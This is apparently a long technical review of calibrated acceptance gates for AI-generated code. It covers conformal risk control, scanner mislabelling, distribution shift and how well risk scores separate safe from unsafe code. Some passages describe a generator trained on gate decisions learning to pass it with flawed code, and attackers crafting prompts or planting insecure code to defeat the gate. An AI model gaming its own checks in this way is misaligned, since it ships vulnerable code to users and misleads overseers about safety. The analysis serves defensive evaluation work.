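Security labels can be misleading because a function that does nothing contains no vulnerabilities, and some methods for making generated code safer produce such functions. Dai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for a function that creates text files containing random digits. Its code worked but allowed a user to write outside the intended directory. When they used CodeGuard+, a method that steers the model's choice of tokens towards secure code, the model produced only the import statements, the function's first line and a return statement.

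They then looked at cases where four such methods had turned working code into broken code that the scanners classified as secure. Removing the vulnerable lines accounted for 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the method.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The study tested three methods for safer code generation on older models such as CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The overestimate is the share of outputs that CodeQL classified as secure divided by the share that passed tests of both function and security, so it reflects broken programs as well as missed vulnerabilities. With SafeCoder, for example, CodeQL classified 64.8% of outputs as secure, while 3.0% passed the tests.

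Their figures can be used to roughly separate the two. Another 37.0% of SafeCoder's outputs did not run properly, and 33.4% ran but failed a test. Even if CodeQL passed every program that did not run properly and every program that passed its tests, it must also have passed at least 24.8 of those 33.4 percentage points, about three quarters of the programs that ran and failed. The same calculation gives at least 53% for the method SVEN and 94% for PromSec. Some of these programs may have failed only a functional test, so the percentages aren't strictly the rates at which CodeQL missed vulnerabilities, but they are more useful than the 21-fold figure.

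Other numbers in the paper appear inconsistent. The abstract states that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs didn't work, but the results give those percentages as shares of all outputs. Under a stricter count, which required CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests all to agree, 10.2% of SafeCoder's outputs were working and secure. That is higher than the 3.0% that passed the tests, which is impossible if both counts used the same tests. The paper also shares three authors with the study by Lunghi and colleagues, and both use versions of the same benchmark, so the two are not fully independent.

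### Bounding incorrect and insecure code together

A team can avoid rewarding empty functions by counting an accepted program as a failure if it is incorrect or insecure. Conformal risk control applies unchanged to this combined loss because raising the threshold still can't reduce it. The team could also set a separate limit for each fault and add the two. If 3% of all programs are incorrect and accepted, and 3% are insecure and accepted, then at most 6% are accepted with either fault. The combined loss usually gives a tighter result because the two groups overlap. If 2% of all programs are accepted with both faults, the combined rate is 4%.

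If broken and insecure programs are both labelled bad, a limit on the joint rate still holds for insecure programs, but a limit on the false acceptance rate may not. If at most 5% of all programs are bad and accepted, then at most 5% are insecure and accepted. But suppose a false-acceptance gate is calibrated on 400 bad programs, of which 300 are broken and 100 work but are insecure. Broken code is often easy to recognise, so the 20 bad programs that the gate accepts could all be working but insecure. The gate would meet its 5% limit while accepting 20% of the working, insecure programs. For this kind of limit, rejecting broken code with ordinary tests first and calibrating only on programs that work is better. *BaxBench* similarly counts weaknesses only in applications that pass every functional test.

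A guarantee about correctness alone doesn't cover security weaknesses in code that produces the right output. In tests on HumanEval, the method of Zhou and colleagues kept its failure rate below the chosen limit in over 90% of cases, but only wrong output counted as a failure.

*Selective Code Generation under Correctness and Security Risk* (ICML 2026) is the most direct test so far of a calibrated gate on code security. It applies conformal risk control to "joint silent failures", which are accepted programs that fail a unit test or trigger a static analyser. Its method, joint-CRC, has the generator write eight programs for each prompt, runs the tests and the analyser on all eight, and groups them by the results. It then accepts code from the largest group that passed both checks, if that group meets a minimum size set by calibration.

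The experiment used two generators and thirteen single-function prompts, each related to a known type of weakness. Joint-CRC accepted correct and clean code in 82.6% of cases, with no joint silent failures. Accepting the first program let bad code through at a rate of 42%, and adding Semgrep as a filter reduced this to 26%. A version calibrated only for security had no security failures but let bad code through at a rate of 34%, so all of that code was functionally wrong. This is good evidence that a security limit alone is not enough.

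The absence of joint failures is much weaker evidence for the calibration. If the same tests and analyser are used to accept the code and to judge it afterwards, an accepted program has already passed every check it will be judged by. A joint silent failure can't occur at any threshold, unless a test gives different results on different runs. A developer could skip calibration, accept any of the eight programs that passed both checks, and also record zero failures. Calibration could only reduce how many programs are accepted. The abstract acknowledges part of this, noting that failures beyond the supplied tests would require separate held-out tests. The same applies to vulnerabilities beyond the analyser's rules.

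Thirteen prompts are also too few for a strict limit. Even if all thirteen were used for calibration, the smallest alpha that conformal risk control could support would be 1/14, or 7.1%. With six, it would be 14.3%. If all thirteen were used for testing and none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 21%. Eight samples per prompt and a second generator add programs but no prompts. The margin of 1.4 percentage points reported for the 82.6% is too narrow to cover variation between prompts, since the standard error with thirteen independent prompts would be about 10 points. The margin probably describes variation between repeated runs on the same prompts.

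Held-out tests would make the combined event possible. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) accepts generated code based on a basic set of tests, then runs a larger set on the accepted code. To check that the larger set could detect anything new, the paper pairs a correct solution for each of 32 tasks with a copy altered to crash on one input found only in the added tests. All 32 faulty copies passed the basic tests and failed the larger set, while the correct solutions passed both. Because the faults were planted, this result shows that the larger set can catch faults the basic tests miss, but not how often real code has such faults.

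A gate like joint-CRC could be built the same way, using some tests for acceptance and the rest, including attacks, for the labels. The number of programs that pass the acceptance tests would then be a real risk score. If only one of eight programs passes them, it seems more likely to fail a hidden test than if all eight pass, and calibration would measure how much more likely.

### Fewer labels of better quality

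The best response to these problems is to calibrate on fewer programs, labeled by attack tests or human reviewers. In the worked example, ten thousand scanner labels could support an alpha of 1%, but if the gate still accepted 80% of the unsafe programs the scanner missed, its true false acceptance rate would be 40.5%. With 59 programs that attack tests have confirmed are unsafe, a team can state a 5% limit on that rate with 95% confidence, provided the programs are independent and representative of the unsafe code the generator writes. The drawback is that the gate must be strict, accepting only programs that look less suspicious than all 59.

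Attack tests take a lot of work to write, and the available collections are small. *Toward Secure Code Generation* presents CodeSecEval, a set of 255 Python tasks covering 77 types of weakness, each with an insecure and a secure solution. About half of DeepSeek's attempts at the SecEvalPlus tasks, a subset of this benchmark, worked but failed a security test. At that rate, generating one program for each of the 255 tasks would yield about 130 unsafe programs. That is enough to limit the acceptance rate of unsafe code to 5% with 95% confidence, or to 1% on average. A 1% limit with 95% confidence requires 299 unsafe programs, and so nearly 600 tasks.

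*SECODEPLT* is much larger, with more than 5,900 samples in Python, Java and C/C++, and includes working attacks. It starts from manually checked examples and produces the rest by altering them in ways that keep the same security flaw. Variants of one example are not independent, so a cautious team would take only one program from each original example.

Human reviewers can label code that has no tests, but how consistently they do so depends on what they are asked. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers only had to decide whether a program contained the one weakness its task was designed around. A second reviewer checked 108 programs, and agreement was nearly perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But a program they labelled secure could still have other weaknesses. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers more broadly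 whether a program had any vulnerability that could be exploited in the context of its task. The engineers agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, with a kappa of 0.36.

A team with many scanner labels can use a small number of expert labels to estimate what the scanner misses. It first fixes the threshold, then draws a random sample of everything the generator writes. The experts only need to examine the sampled programs that the gate accepts and the scanner doesn't mark. If the sample has 299 programs and the experts find no flaws, the team can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the generator's programs are accepted with a flaw the scanner missed. It can then add this 1% to the limit it calibrated with the scanner labels. If the gate accepts 32% of programs, as in the earlier running example, the experts have to review at most about 96 of the 299.

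In the worked example, 16% of all programs are unsafe, unrecognised and accepted by the gate. Even a much smaller audit would reveal this problem, since a random sample of 20 programs has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. The experts still have to notice the flaw, so the team has to decide in advance what to do when they disagree. Of the 50 programs that the two engineers labelled, 36% count as unsafe if both have to object and 70% if one objection is enough.

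## Whether new code resembles the calibration code

Even if every label is correct, the team's limit holds for the next program only if that program is exchangeable with the calibration programs. A new repository, a vaguer prompt or a model update can break this condition without any visible sign. How badly the limit then fails depends on which rate the team limits and on whether the change affects the risk scores of unsafe code.

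### What a shift adds to a 5% limit

The false acceptance rate depends only on the scores of unsafe programs. Let epsilon be the total variation distance between the distributions of those scores before and after a change, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. Acceptance, where the score falls below the threshold, is one such event, so the change can raise the false acceptance rate by at most epsilon. If epsilon is 0.10, a 5% limit becomes a 15% limit.

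The rate can come close to that. If one unsafe program in ten now has a flaw that the score misses completely, the gate accepts all of those and 5% of the rest, or 14.5% of unsafe programs in total. A shift of the same size that makes unsafe code look more suspicious would lower the rate instead.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav et al., 2026) gives the same bound for a phishing filter. The bound limits how often the filter flags legitimate emails, which correspond to unsafe programs in a code gate. With a threshold set for a 1% limit on legitimate emails from the company Enron, a BERT classifier flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another public collection, SpamAssassin. With the threshold set on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, GPT-4o flagged 1.7%. Three other combinations stayed below 1%, although a simple classifier could tell from the text which source an email came from with 97.7%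 accuracy. Likewise, the limit for a code gate can roughly hold even when new code looks very different from the calibration code, provided the scores of unsafe programs stay much the same.

A team rarely knows epsilon. Estimating it takes labelled unsafe programs from the new setting, and a team with 59 of them can recalibrate on them with 95% confidence, so it no longer needs to know epsilon.

The calibration set can also be unrepresentative from the start. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed examples are not a random sample, because they come from cases that somebody happened to clear or review. A team's file of known vulnerabilities probably contains too many of the flaws that scanners and reviewers find easily. Those flaws tend to have high risk scores, so a threshold calibrated on the file would be too high.

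### When the generator writes more unsafe code

In the earlier example, unsafe programs rose from 40% to 60% of the output, while the score distributions of safe and unsafe programs did not change. The unsafe share of accepted code therefore rose faster than the joint rate, as the table shows for a gate that accepts 75% of safe programs.

| Rate | 40% of programs unsafe | 60% of programs unsafe |
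|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Joint unsafe acceptance rate | 5% | 7.5% |
| Unsafe share of accepted code | 10% | 20% |

For any gate, the odds that an accepted program is unsafe rise by a factor of 2.25. If exactly 5% of the programs a gate accepted were unsafe before the shift, just meeting a 5% limit, 10.6% would be unsafe after it. To stay within the 5% limit after the shift, the team would have had to calibrate the gate to a 2.3% limit.

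A joint limit is easier to maintain. The team can calibrate on unsafe programs alone and set the false acceptance limit to the joint limit divided by the largest share of unsafe code it expects. For example, if the joint limit is 5% and the team expects at most 60% of the code to be unsafe, the false acceptance limit is 8.3%.

*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) examines methods that select from a whole batch of candidates while limiting the expected share of wrong selections. It calculates how far that share can exceed the limit when the proportion of bad candidates changes. In its application, choosing molecules for laboratory tests, if molecules that would fail rise from 20% of the calibration data to 80% of the new batch, the expected share of wrong selections can reach nearly 40% under a nominal 10% limit.

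Comparing candidates only with labelled non-targets avoids this problem, as long as the non-targets' scores don't change. For code, this would limit the unsafe share of accepted programs even when the generator's base rate changes. But the method has to accept either no programs or at least a minimum number. For a batch of 1,000 and a 5% limit, that minimum is 50 with 399 unsafe calibration programs and 1,000 with 19.

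The batch method is also fragile. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 programs share a new vulnerability and score lower than every unsafe calibration program. If no safe program scores that low, the method could accept only those 50, so all the accepted code would be unsafe. Choi proves that such failures can bring the share of wrong selections close to 100% in large batches.

### Several programs from one prompt

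Sampling many programs for each prompt is an easy way to enlarge a calibration set, but programs written for the same prompt resemble each other more than they resemble a program written for a new prompt. The calibration programs are therefore not exchangeable with the new program.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a team collects 100 unsafe programs from each of four prompts, and all the programs for a prompt get the same score. For an alpha of 5%, the rank rule takes the 20th lowest of the 400 scores, which belongs to the prompt with the lowest score. An unsafe program from a fifth prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five prompts, so it has a 20% chance of scoring lowest and being accepted, which is four times the limit.

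With 20 unsafe programs from each of 20 prompts, the average rate is 1/21, or 4.8%, which is within the limit. The high-confidence version still fails. It uses the 13th lowest score, which again belongs to the lowest-scoring prompt, so the rate stays within 5% for only 64% of calibration sets instead of 95%. Real scores vary within a prompt, so the shortfall would usually be smaller.

Sampling whole prompts fixes this. The team either generates one program per prompt and keeps only the unsafe ones, or uses the prompt-level rule for candidate pools. Choosing one unsafe program from every prompt that produced any would give too much weight to prompts on which the generator rarely produces unsafe code.

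Prompts from one project can resemble each other too, because they share code and conventions. If the team will use the gate in projects outside the calibration set, it should sample projects and take one program from each. A 5% limit then requires at least 19 projects that each yield an unsafe program, or 59 for 95% confidence. If the team will use the gate only in the same few projects, a random sample of prompts from them is enough.

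### New repositories and vaguer prompts

A coding agent reads the surrounding code before it writes, so the same request can produce different code in different repositories. Sun and colleagues measured this with 20 pairs of tasks from five open-source C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent has to rewrite a deleted piece of code where a memory-safety vulnerability once occurred. The two tasks in a pair differ only in whether similar code elsewhere in the repository contains the necessary safety check. An implementation counts as secure if the project builds and a known attack input no longer triggers the vulnerability.

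Insecure surrounding code reduced the share of secure implementations for all five models, by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. Each percentage comes from five attempts at each of 20 tasks, so it is less precise than one from 100 independent attempts. When the agents had to explain a vulnerable choice, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the repository.

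The effect was much smaller when the agent didn't need the existing code. In 96 tasks, the agent was asked to write a new web application in a repository that contained unrelated ones. Compared with an empty repository, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Telling the agent to follow the existing style increased the drop for the model GLM 5.3 from 4.5 to 9 points.

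These are mostly changes in the base rate, which are worst for a limit on the unsafe share of accepted code. If a gate accepts 5% of unsafe programs and half of safe ones, and all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the C and C++ tasks are treated as vulnerabilities, 1% of the accepted code would be unsafe in the secure repositories and 12% in the insecure ones.

The scores may change as well. A vulnerability copied from a nearby file matches the style of the repository, so a score based on how predictable the code is would probably make it look less suspicious. The false acceptance rate would then rise too. Sun and colleagues measured how often the code was vulnerable but not how it scored, so the size of this effect is unknown. Accepted vulnerabilities also become examples for the agent's later work, so a repository can drift from its calibration set even if nobody changes the model or the prompts.

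Vaguer prompts also change the code. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks, ranging from an expert's precise description to a novice's incomplete and sometimes contradictory one. None of the versions mentioned security. They had ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, write the code, then ran an automated check based on expert templates to find weaknesses in the programs that worked.

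| Type of weakness | Insecure with precise prompts | Insecure with the vaguest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and exceptions | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Failed protection mechanisms, such as cryptography | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| Injection and similar input flaws | 31.3% | 30.8% |

Rewording the prompts without making them vaguer had little effect. The overall trend was similar in Java and, with more exceptions, in C and C++. The models are now old, and the contradictions make the vaguest prompts an extreme case, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

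For a gate, the uneven rise across types of weakness matters more than the overall rise. If every task yielded a similar number of working programs, the results for all eight types imply that insecure code rose from about 20% to 35% of the output. Access-control and error-handling flaws rose from 22% to 37% of the insecure programs. The mix of types shifted by a total variation distance of about 0.20, so the guaranteed limit on the false acceptance rate would rise from 5% to 25%, even if scores within each type stayed the same. The actual rate would probably rise less. It would reach 8.4% if every unsafe program the gate accepts had an access-control or error-handling flaw.

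Recalibrating on prompts from the gate's users repairs this kind of shift, but using carefully written benchmark prompts does not. The team also needs to recalibrate for a new programming language, because different languages can have different flaws. For example, C programs can have memory-safety flaws that rarely occur in Python. The gate can detect which language a program uses, so the team can set a separate threshold for each language.

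### A new model, or one trained to pass the gate

The false acceptance limit can fail even when a new model is safer than the old one. Suppose the old model writes 400 unsafe programs in 1,000, and the gate accepts 20 of them. The new model writes only 200, but the flaws it avoids are all ones that the gate used to catch. The gate still accepts 20 unsafe programs, so the false acceptance rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The joint rate stays at 2%. If the gate accepts half of all safe programs, the unsafe share of accepted code falls from 6.3% to 4.8%.

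Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change to the scoring model or its prompt. The team can reuse the old labels for this. If the generator changes, the old programs no longer represent its output, so the team has to generate new ones and label them. Labeling is fairly easy with attack tests because the team can rerun them on the new programs, whereas human reviewers have to start again. Public benchmark tasks may no longer be representative if the new model was trained on them, because it would then write safer code for those tasks than for its users' prompts.

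Training a generator on the gate's decisions does more damage. Suppose a team fine-tunes the generator on accepted programs until its output is indistinguishable from them. Every program now scores below the threshold, including the unsafe ones, so the false acceptance rate is 100%. In the running example, 6.3% of accepted programs were unsafe, so 6.3% of the new generator's programs are unsafe, down from 40% before fine-tuning. But the joint rate rises from 2% to 6.3% because the gate no longer rejects any of them.

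Reinforcement learning that rewards acceptance could be worse, because it rewards flawed code that the scorer fails to flag. Recalibrating on code from the generator after it has been trained and frozen restores the limit. But if the remaining unsafe programs score much like the safe ones, the new gate will reject nearly everything, as it would with a random score. Keeping the gate's score out of training avoids this problem.

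### Attackers who choose the input

An attacker who writes prompts can push the false acceptance rate above its limit without changing the generator or the score. A 5% rate is an average over prompts, so the gate might accept nearly every unsafe program for a few of them. Ordinary users rarely write those prompts, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it. An attacker can also plant insecure code for the agent to copy. Sun and colleagues excluded deliberate planting from their study, but note that it would work the same way.

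Sampling whole prompts or projects doesn't help here, because the attacker's choices are not random draws from the same population as the calibration code. Recalibrating helps only if the team can reproduce what the attacker will do.

The nearest measurements come from a different task, detecting prompt injection, which means finding hidden instructions in the text that a language model reads. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three released detectors so that 1% of harmless inputs would raise an alarm, then kept it fixed while the inputs changed. The worst detector's false alarm rate reached 40% and 46% on other kinds of harmless input. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks after the change, but they had already missed 53% to 84% before it, and the thresholds were never meant to limit missed attacks.

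Recalibration is more useful when the detector still tends to score attacks above harmless inputs. Biswas also used a general language model as a detector, and the share of attacks it missed rose from 31% to 81% on one new kind of attack. It still scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input 91% of the time, so a new threshold could have recovered much of the loss. For one of the released detectors, that figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A team could recalibrate a code gate in either situation and get a valid limit, but the gate would still accept much of the safe code only in the first situation.

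*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested conformal prediction under attack in network intrusion detection rather than code generation. Calibrating on traffic with the alterations expected from the attacker restored the guarantee. But when the attacker could query the model's scores and adapt, the share of cases in which the prediction set contained the true answer fell by up to 19 percentage points.

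Li then scored only features that the attacker could not influence, even indirectly. None of 180 attack attempts changed these features, but using only them reduced accuracy by 7 to 14 points. This defence would be hard to apply to a code gate, because someone who controls the prompt can influence almost every line of the program.

### Reweighting old calibration programs

If the team knows how the new code differs from the old, it may be able to correct for the difference without new labels. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such cases are in the new code divided by how common they were in the old.

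Suppose a calibration set has 300 unsafe Python programs and 100 unsafe C programs, and the gate accepts 2% of the former and 14% of the latter, or 5% overall. In a new project, 90% of the unsafe code is in C, so the false acceptance rate rises to 12.8%. The weights are 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 for C and 0.1/0.75 = 0.13 for Python. The gate then accepts a new program only if

(weight of the unsafe calibration programs that score no higher + w) / (weight of all unsafe calibration programs + w) ≤ alpha

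where w is the new program's own weight. With equal weights this is the ordinary rank rule. For a new C program and an alpha of 5%, the weighted rule allows at most four of the 100 unsafe C programs to score as low as the new one, and the overall limit returns to 5%.

The team can calculate the weights without knowing which new programs are unsafe, as long as the chance that a program in each language is unsafe hasn't changed. The language shares among all programs then give the same weights as the shares among unsafe programs, up to a constant factor that cancels out of the rule.

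Tibshirani and colleagues deliberately shifted the test data in an experiment on noise measurements from aircraft wings. Prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 82.2% of the time. Using the correct weights raised this to 90.8%, but the result varied more between random splits because a few heavily weighted cases dominated the calculation. The formula they use for effective sample size gives about 123 for the 400 programs in the example above.

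The method assumes that the relation between a case's features and its label stays the same. In the example, the only feature is the language, so unsafe C programs in the new project must also have the same scores as before. If they contain new kinds of flaw, the weights are wrong. Adding the framework, the prompt's length and the code itself as features makes the assumption more believable, but the likelihood ratio becomes much harder to estimate. Reweighting also can't cover a kind of program missing from the calibration set, so if every calibration program is in Python, no weights will produce a threshold for C.

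Large weights are a particular problem for a team that wants confidence in its own gate, not just in the average over many gates. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of cases has a weight of about 21 and the rest have a weight of about 1. Bounds that depend on the largest weight treat the calibration set as if it were about 21 times smaller, so 399 unsafe programs would count as about 19. The paper develops sharper bounds for this reason.

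Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights in a different way, for shifts that nobody can describe exactly. The team fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, with lower weights for cases it trusts less, such as older ones. The error rate then exceeds alpha by at most

(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

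where wᵢ is the weight of case i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases whose distributions differ by epsilon, dᵢ is at most 2 × epsilon − epsilon².

Suppose 300 of the 399 unsafe programs come from an old model with an epsilon of 0.10, and 99 come from the current one. With equal weights, the 5% limit becomes 19%. Reducing the old programs' weight to 0.1 lowers it to 9.4%, and dropping them restores 5%. Here the 99 current programs are enough, so dropping the old ones is the best choice.

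Fixed weights are more useful when code changes gradually. Barber and colleagues tested them on electricity use in Australia, where the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch while the weighted version stayed close to it. If the cases turn out to be exchangeable, fixed weights preserve the original guarantee, but weights based on a wrongly estimated likelihood ratio do not. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to conformal risk control, which a team would need for a joint limit.

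### Updating the threshold as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), avoid assumptions about the shift by correcting the threshold after each new label. For a code gate, the team replaces the fixed alpha with a working level. After each new program that turns out to be unsafe, it sets

new level = old level + gamma × (alpha − error)

where the error is 1 if the gate accepted the program and 0 if it rejected it, and gamma is a small step size. With an alpha of 5% and a gamma of 0.01, every accepted unsafe program lowers the working level by 0.95 percentage points and every rejected one raises it by 0.05. The level stays steady when the gate accepts one unsafe program in 20.

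If the level falls to zero or below, the gate rejects everything until the rejections raise the level above zero, so the level never falls far below zero. Adding up the steps shows that after T unsafe programs, the average acceptance rate exceeds 5% by at most about 6/T. The upper bound is therefore about 11% after 100 unsafe programs and 5.6% after 1,000, even if an attacker chose the programs.

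*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the stream of data. In the example, an attacker could get the first six unsafe programs accepted. The gate would then have to reject at least 15 more before it could accept another, but by then the first six might already be in use.

The team also has to keep checking programs for safety, including ones the gate accepted. If reviewers examine only rejected programs, every unsafe program they find counts as a correct rejection and raises the working level, which doubles from 5% to 10% after 100 such programs. The gate becomes more permissive while its record shows no errors. To avoid this, the team has to choose programs for review at random, before the gate accepts or rejects them.

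## How much safe code gets through, and which weaknesses slip past

Recalibrating a gate can restore its limit on accepting unsafe code, but it can't make the gate accept more safe code. How much safe code gets through depends on how well the risk score separates safe code from unsafe code, and most of the scores that researchers have measured on code separate them poorly. The 5% limit is an average over all unsafe programs, so a gate can meet it while accepting a large share of one dangerous type.

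### Reading the cost off a curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a score's trade-off between safety and usefulness by plotting, at each possible threshold, the share of safe programs the gate would accept against the share of unsafe ones. Textbooks usually plot the shares flagged instead, which gives the same information. To see how much safe code gets through under a 5% limit, the team finds the point where the gate accepts 5% of unsafe programs and reads off the share of safe programs it accepts.

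Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe program scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Two curves with the same area can have different shapes, so the AUROC alone doesn't fix the value at 5%. If safe and unsafe scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two are related like this:

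| AUROC | Safe code accepted when the gate accepts 5% of unsafe code |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

Under this assumption, a gate needs an AUROC of about 0.88 to accept half of the safe code.

### The generator's own confidence

A team could prompt the generator to rate its confidence that its code is secure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The models generated 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. A program counted as secure only if it passed every functional test and no exploit worked. This was true of about 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 17% of Gemini's and 6% of Qwen's.

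Suppose a gate without conformal calibration accepted a program whenever the model that wrote it rated it at least 80% likely to be secure. Based on the study's figures, the gate would accept about 39% of GPT-4o-mini's insecure programs, 21% of Gemini's and 41% of Qwen's. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, Siddiq and colleagues also calculated confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to its tokens. A gate using that measure with the same 80% cut-off would accept nearly all of the two models' insecure programs.

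The models were even more overconfident when they had to fix a known vulnerability in a real repository. In 83.2% of cases, GPT-4o-mini was at least 80% confident in a patch that was insecure. The paper gives two figures for this rate on single-file tasks, 16.9% and 33.9%, so the size of the increase is unclear. The type of task also changed, so the repository may not explain the whole increase.

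A conformal gate uses only the order of the scores, so overconfidence alone would not make it ineffective. A model that assigned 95% confidence to every insecure program and 99% to every secure one would be badly overconfident, but its scores would still separate the two groups perfectly. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) makes the same point about systems that accept some predictions and defer the rest to a person.

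One study tested 13 measures of uncertainty, and three standard methods of correcting them, on seven models trained to find defects and vulnerabilities in existing C and C++ functions. For one vulnerability detector, CodeBERT, a correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the accuracy of its accepted predictions, averaged over all possible rejection rates, stayed at about 75%. A team should therefore choose a risk score by its ROC curve, even if another score gives more accurate probabilities. It also has to rank programs by the predicted chance of a vulnerability rather than by the detector's certainty, because a detector can be very certain that a program is unsafe.

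Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, provide the best evidence on how well a generator's uncertainty ranks its own code. They ran functional and security tests on 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks. Among working programs, the generator's average uncertainty about its tokens had an AUROC of 0.61, which corresponds to accepting about 11% of safe code in the table above. On the CWEval tasks the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. For two small coding agents, tested on only 80 tasks, it was 0.40.

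Rahman and colleagues also prove a limit on what confidently written code can reveal. Let S be whether the finished program is secure, W a stretch of its code, and Hₜ the entropy of the generator's distribution at token t, which measures how unpredictable that token is. Then, given the code before the stretch,

information that W carries about S ≤ expected sum of Hₜ over the tokens in W.

Suppose a model calls the YAML library with its unsafe default 99% of the time and with the safe constructor 1% of the time. If a single token decides between them, that token's entropy is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two equally likely options. Seeing the token therefore adds very little information about security beyond what the prompt and earlier code already provide.

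This proof compares different runs from the same starting point, while a gate compares programs written for different prompts. The proof doesn't rule out using confidence as a risk score, so the measured AUROC is the stronger evidence. A reviewer who knows the YAML library could also still recognise the default call as unsafe.

### Agreement among samples

Most insecure code comes from prompts for which all of a model's programs are insecure, so a warning based on differences in security between those programs would miss it. In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, 86% of insecure working programs had only insecure siblings, meaning other programs by the same model for the same task at the same temperature. Each model wrote just three programs per task at each temperature, so a program had at most two siblings, and larger samples would probably lower the figure.

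Siddiq and colleagues sampled 20 programs per task, and their results also suggest that programs for the same task tend to have the same security label. If p is the share of a task's programs that are secure, then p(1 − p) is zero when all 20 have the same label. For GPT-4o-mini at the highest temperature, p(1 − p) averaged 0.03 across tasks. It would have averaged about 0.10 if every program had had the same 12% chance of being secure, whatever the task.

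When p itself is used as the measure of confidence, it has almost no calibration error, because it comes from running the security tests on the samples. A team therefore can't compute p for a new prompt that has no such tests, and is left with a method like CodeRefuser, which misses vulnerabilities that all the samples share.

### Detectors trained on known vulnerabilities

A trained detector learns from past vulnerabilities instead of relying on the generator's opinion of its own code. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-JEV*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to give each function a vulnerability score. They tested an average of five such models on 7,270 functions from 57 open-source projects, of which 322 were vulnerable. The AUROC was 0.814. None of the test functions came from a study of generated code, but the paper gives enough counts to follow the curve:

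| Unsafe functions accepted | Safe functions accepted |
|---|---|
| 5.0% (16 of 322) | 46% |
| 6.5% (21 of 322) | 48% |
| 18% (59 of 322) | 65% |
| 70% (225 of 322) | 95% |
| 90% (289 of 322) | 99% |

At a 5% false acceptance rate, the gate would accept 46% of safe functions. The normal-distribution table gives about 35%, so the table is only a rough guide. Jev 1.13, a commercial scoring model from TypeSafe AI, also accepted 46% of safe functions at its default threshold, but it accepted 39 of the 322 vulnerable ones (12%) as well. Reducing that rate to 5% would require a stricter threshold, at which Jev could accept no more than 46% of safe functions.

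If the same rates held for generated code, 6.7% of accepted programs would be unsafe when 40% of the generator's programs are unsafe, and 1.6% when 13% are.

They probably wouldn't hold, because the detector is better at recognising risky kinds of code than actual flaws. The test set included 271 pairs of a vulnerable function and its patched version. The detector scored the vulnerable version higher in only 47.6% of pairs, slightly below chance, even though it had been trained to rank each vulnerable function above its patched version and up to two unchanged functions from the same file. A version trained only on ordinary labelled examples did so in 32.8% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that security patches add bounds checks and error handling, which a detector may learn to associate with dangerous code.

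Ranking functions by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the same test set. A detector can therefore get a respectable AUROC by separating long functions, such as parsers, from short ones, such as logging helpers. A code gate also has to distinguish a safe version of a YAML importer from an unsafe one, and a detector that relies on length might well reject both.

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) reports a similar problem with detectors trained entirely on such pairs. The false alarm rate was 9.4% for the tenth of patched functions whose internal representations in the model least resembled vulnerable training code, and 58.8% for the tenth whose representations most resembled it. A gate is most likely to reject safe code that does something dangerous correctly.

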